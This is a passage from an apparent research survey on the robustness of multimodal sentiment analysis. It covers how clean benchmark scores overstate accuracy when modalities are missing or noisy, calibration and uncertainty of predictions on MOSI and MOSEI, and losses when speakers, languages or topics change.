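The example model is right on 82% of intact clips and 44% of clips without text. These are roughly MISA's scores on MOSI from the section on text dominance. Both are F1 scores, treated here as accuracy, and the 44% is an estimate. The last column shows the overstatement for a model that instead answers "negative" whenever the text is missing, which is right 57.8% of the time on MOSI.

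| Clips without text | Expected accuracy | Overstatement | Overstatement with a fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 81.2% | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 78.2% | 3.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 30% | 70.6% | 11.4 points | 7.3 points |

At 2%, the overstatement is too small to notice because it is within the margin of error on MOSI's test set. At 30%, it is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the eleven models that Mao and colleagues trained on MOSI. All three rows describe the same model and differ only in the frequency, which benchmarks don't report.

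The formula implies that the loss should grow in proportion to the share of damaged clips. Hazarika and colleagues damaged the text in different shares of the test clips, so their results can check this. The table shows how many percentage points the F1 of MMIM, one of their five models, fell.

| Share of clips damaged | MOSI, missing text | MOSI, noisy text | MOSEI, missing text | MOSEI, noisy text |
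|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.34 | 1.52 | 0.93 | 1.71 |
| 10% | 4.16 | 2.10 | 2.43 | 2.64 |
| 15% | 2.78 | 4.65 | 4.13 | 4.67 |
| 30% | 9.37 | 9.55 | 8.15 | 9.18 |

On MOSEI, the loss is roughly proportional to the share of clips damaged, at about 0.3 points for each 1%. The pattern is less regular on MOSI, where missing text in 10% of the test clips (fewer than 70) did more harm than missing text in 15%.

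The same formula shows which faults matter most. Lin and colleagues' methods scored an average of 0.7 points higher on MOSI with audio and video than with text alone. If a tenth of a product's clips lost both, the expected loss would be about 0.07 points. Losing faces at the rates measured above would therefore hardly affect a text-dominated model on clips like MOSI's, but it would matter more on clips like those in CH-SIMS v2, where the face conveys more of the sentiment. Transcription errors occur in most clips, so even a moderate average loss per affected clip would lower the expected score by almost the same amount.

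Real faults are harder to add up than this. *QA-MoE* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier methods for treating noise and missing input as separate cases, and proposes a continuous spectrum of reliability instead. With such a spectrum, the sum in the formula would become an integral over severity. Jiang and colleagues add that faults in real use are often unknown and change over time, so a frequency measured in January may be wrong by June. A(c) can also differ between a benchmark and a product, for example if people turn away from the camera when they are upset.

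Clean scores therefore overstate accuracy for some products but not for others. They clearly do for a system that often loses its transcript. For a tool that analyses clearly spoken video reviews with a recent speech recogniser, transcription errors may cause almost no overstatement.

A defender could also fairly say that clean scores were only meant to compare models under equal conditions, and that any overstatement is the reader's mistake. Even on that view, someone who wants to know how a model will do in use needs different evidence.

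### Confidence, calibration and declining to answer

Accuracy is only part of reliability. A model that is wrong on 20% of clips but flags most of those errors is easier to rely on than one that is wrong on 15% and flags none. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on about 90% of the clips for which it reports 90% confidence.

A model can pass a calibration check overall and still be badly calibrated on damaged clips. Suppose the model in the example above reports 82% confidence on every clip. That is exactly right for intact clips but 38 points too high for clips without text. If 2% of clips lack text, average confidence is less than one point above average accuracy, so the model looks well calibrated overall. Testers therefore need to check calibration separately for each condition.

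Most fusion models in this field output only a sentiment score, so there is no confidence estimate to check. Several recent papers use the word "reliability", but usually for a weight inside the model. Jiang and colleagues estimate a number for each modality of each clip as a proxy for how trustworthy that modality is, and use it to decide how much the modality counts. When they replaced this weighting with an ordinary one, the mean absolute error rose on both MOSI and MOSEI, while seven-class accuracy fell on MOSI and barely changed on MOSEI. They suggest that the weighting contributes more to "prediction calibration" than to accuracy. But mean absolute error measures the size of the errors, not whether the model can identify which predictions are likely to be wrong. By contrast, *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* warns readers not to treat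 its predicted probabilities as confidence estimates.

Zou, Wei and Zhang (2026) argue in *DEAR* that earlier methods concentrate on filling in missing features and neglect the risk of deciding under high uncertainty. Their model reconstructs the missing modality and estimates how faithful the reconstruction is. It relies more on combining the modalities when the reconstruction seems faithful, and otherwise shifts weight to a second, more cautious route. This is a sensible way to avoid trusting bad reconstructions, but a faithful reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a clip can be ambiguous even with every modality present. The quality of the reconstruction and the trustworthiness of the final answer therefore need separate tests.

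Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Are You SURE?*, tested the final answer directly. They started from a model trained on MOSEI, adapted it to MOSI with half of each modality's training samples removed, and made it output an uncertainty with every prediction. The uncertainty has two parts, one for the reconstruction of a missing modality and one for the model itself. The training rewards agreement between uncertainty and error through the loss

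L = 1 − r(σ², ε²),

where σ² is the predicted uncertainty, ε² is the squared error and r is the ordinary correlation between them. The table shows the results on MOSI.

| Input | Two-class accuracy | Mean absolute error | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and audio | 89.0% | 0.583 | 0.485 |
| Text alone | 89.4% | 0.602 | 0.381 |
| Audio alone | 68.4% | 1.148 | 0.18 |

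The model's uncertainty estimates are much less informative when the text is missing, even though the errors are much larger. With text and audio, the uncertainty accounts for about 24% of the variation in squared error (0.485²), but with audio alone it accounts for about 3%. Even so, this is an improvement on the three standard methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared, whose correlations were about 0.1 or lower. The uncertainty does rise on average when the text is missing, so it reflects the higher risk of audio-only clips as a group, but it is a much worse guide to which of those clips the model has got wrong.

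The loss also ignores scale. If the true squared errors of three clips are 1, 2 and 3 and the model predicts uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is perfect although every uncertainty is ten times too small. Such a model can rank clips from lowest to highest expected error, but a user can't read its uncertainty as the size of that error without rescaling it using new data.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried letting the model pass uncertain cases to a person, on a dataset of human actions rather than sentiment. They report that accuracy fell as the model deferred more cases, and attribute this to the remaining cases being harder. But if the uncertainty picks out likely mistakes, deferring the most uncertain cases should leave easier ones and raise accuracy. The drop may have occurred because they counted deferred cases as wrong. If not, the result undermines their conclusion that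 the uncertainty is a reliable guide to which predictions to trust.

A system can, in principle, remove the overstatement by declining to answer. In the example with 10% of clips lacking text, a system that declines those clips answers 90% of all clips and is right on 82% of those, which matches its clean score. But the system has to notice the fault. An empty transcript is easy to detect but a misheard word is not, so the system would have to rely on its confidence to catch it. Al Nazi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5's confidence hardly changed while its accuracy fell by 26 points, which suggests that general-purpose models can't yet be relied on to catch such faults either.

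### New speakers, languages and topics

Some failures occur when every modality is present and undamaged, so no corruption test can reveal them. Cambria and colleagues measured two such failures in an older type of model that fed neural network features into a simple classifier.

The first comparison is between tests on people who also appear in the training clips and tests on people the model has never seen. All figures are macro F1, in per cent.

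| Input | MOSI, familiar speakers | MOSI, new speakers | IEMOCAP, familiar speakers | IEMOCAP, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.0 | 75.2 | 67.9 | 65.1 |
| Audio | 64.0 | 57.1 | 66.2 | 51.5 |
| Video | 62.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 | 41.8 |
| Audio and video | 66.7 | 62.4 | 73.9 | 52.2 |

On IEMOCAP, which has only ten speakers, the loss on new speakers is under three points for text but between 15 and 22 points for voice and face. People seem to differ more in how they sound and look when they are angry or happy than in the words they use. A model that relies on words should therefore transfer better to new speakers, which is one advantage of text dominance. A model that has learned to use the face well may be more fragile if its training data has few speakers. Clean scores on CH-SIMS may hide similar losses, because its training and test sets probably share speakers.

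The researchers then trained the model on MOSI and tested it on MOUD, a set of 448 positive and negative clips from Spanish product reviews.

| Input | Trained and tested on MOSI | Trained and tested on MOUD | Trained on MOSI, tested on MOUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.2 | 48.4 | 50.9 |
| Audio | 57.1 | 53.7 | 41.6 |
| Video | 58.5 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| All three | 76.7 | 67.9 | 52.4 |

The score with all three modalities fell from 76.7% to 52.4%, which is close to chance. A model trained on MOUD itself reached only 67.9%, so roughly nine points of the 24-point fall reflect how hard MOUD is for this type of model, and the other 15 or so come from having trained on MOSI.

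The change of language explains much of this failure. The text features came from word vectors trained on English news, which are of little use for Spanish. Cambria and colleagues say that a test within one language would be more informative, but that no suitable datasets existed at the time. The experiment therefore shows how badly a model can fail on clean input, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a change in topic or recording style. The English clips in the M-SENA test differ from MOSI mainly in material, and most of the drop in accuracy on them remained after the noisy and incomplete clips were removed.

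Unfamiliar input and missing input can also occur together, for instance when a new user in a new setting has a broken camera. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* trains and tests for both at once, on the grounds that existing methods have trouble with the combination.

In the expected-accuracy formula, changes of speaker, topic and language differ from faults in an important way: they occur much more often. A camera may fail in 2% of clips, but in most products nearly every speaker is new to the model. If a missing transcript lowers accuracy by 38 points, as in the example, then a five-point loss across all clips lowers expected accuracy as much as losing the transcript in 13% of them. A corruption test on MOSI would not measure any of that five-point loss.
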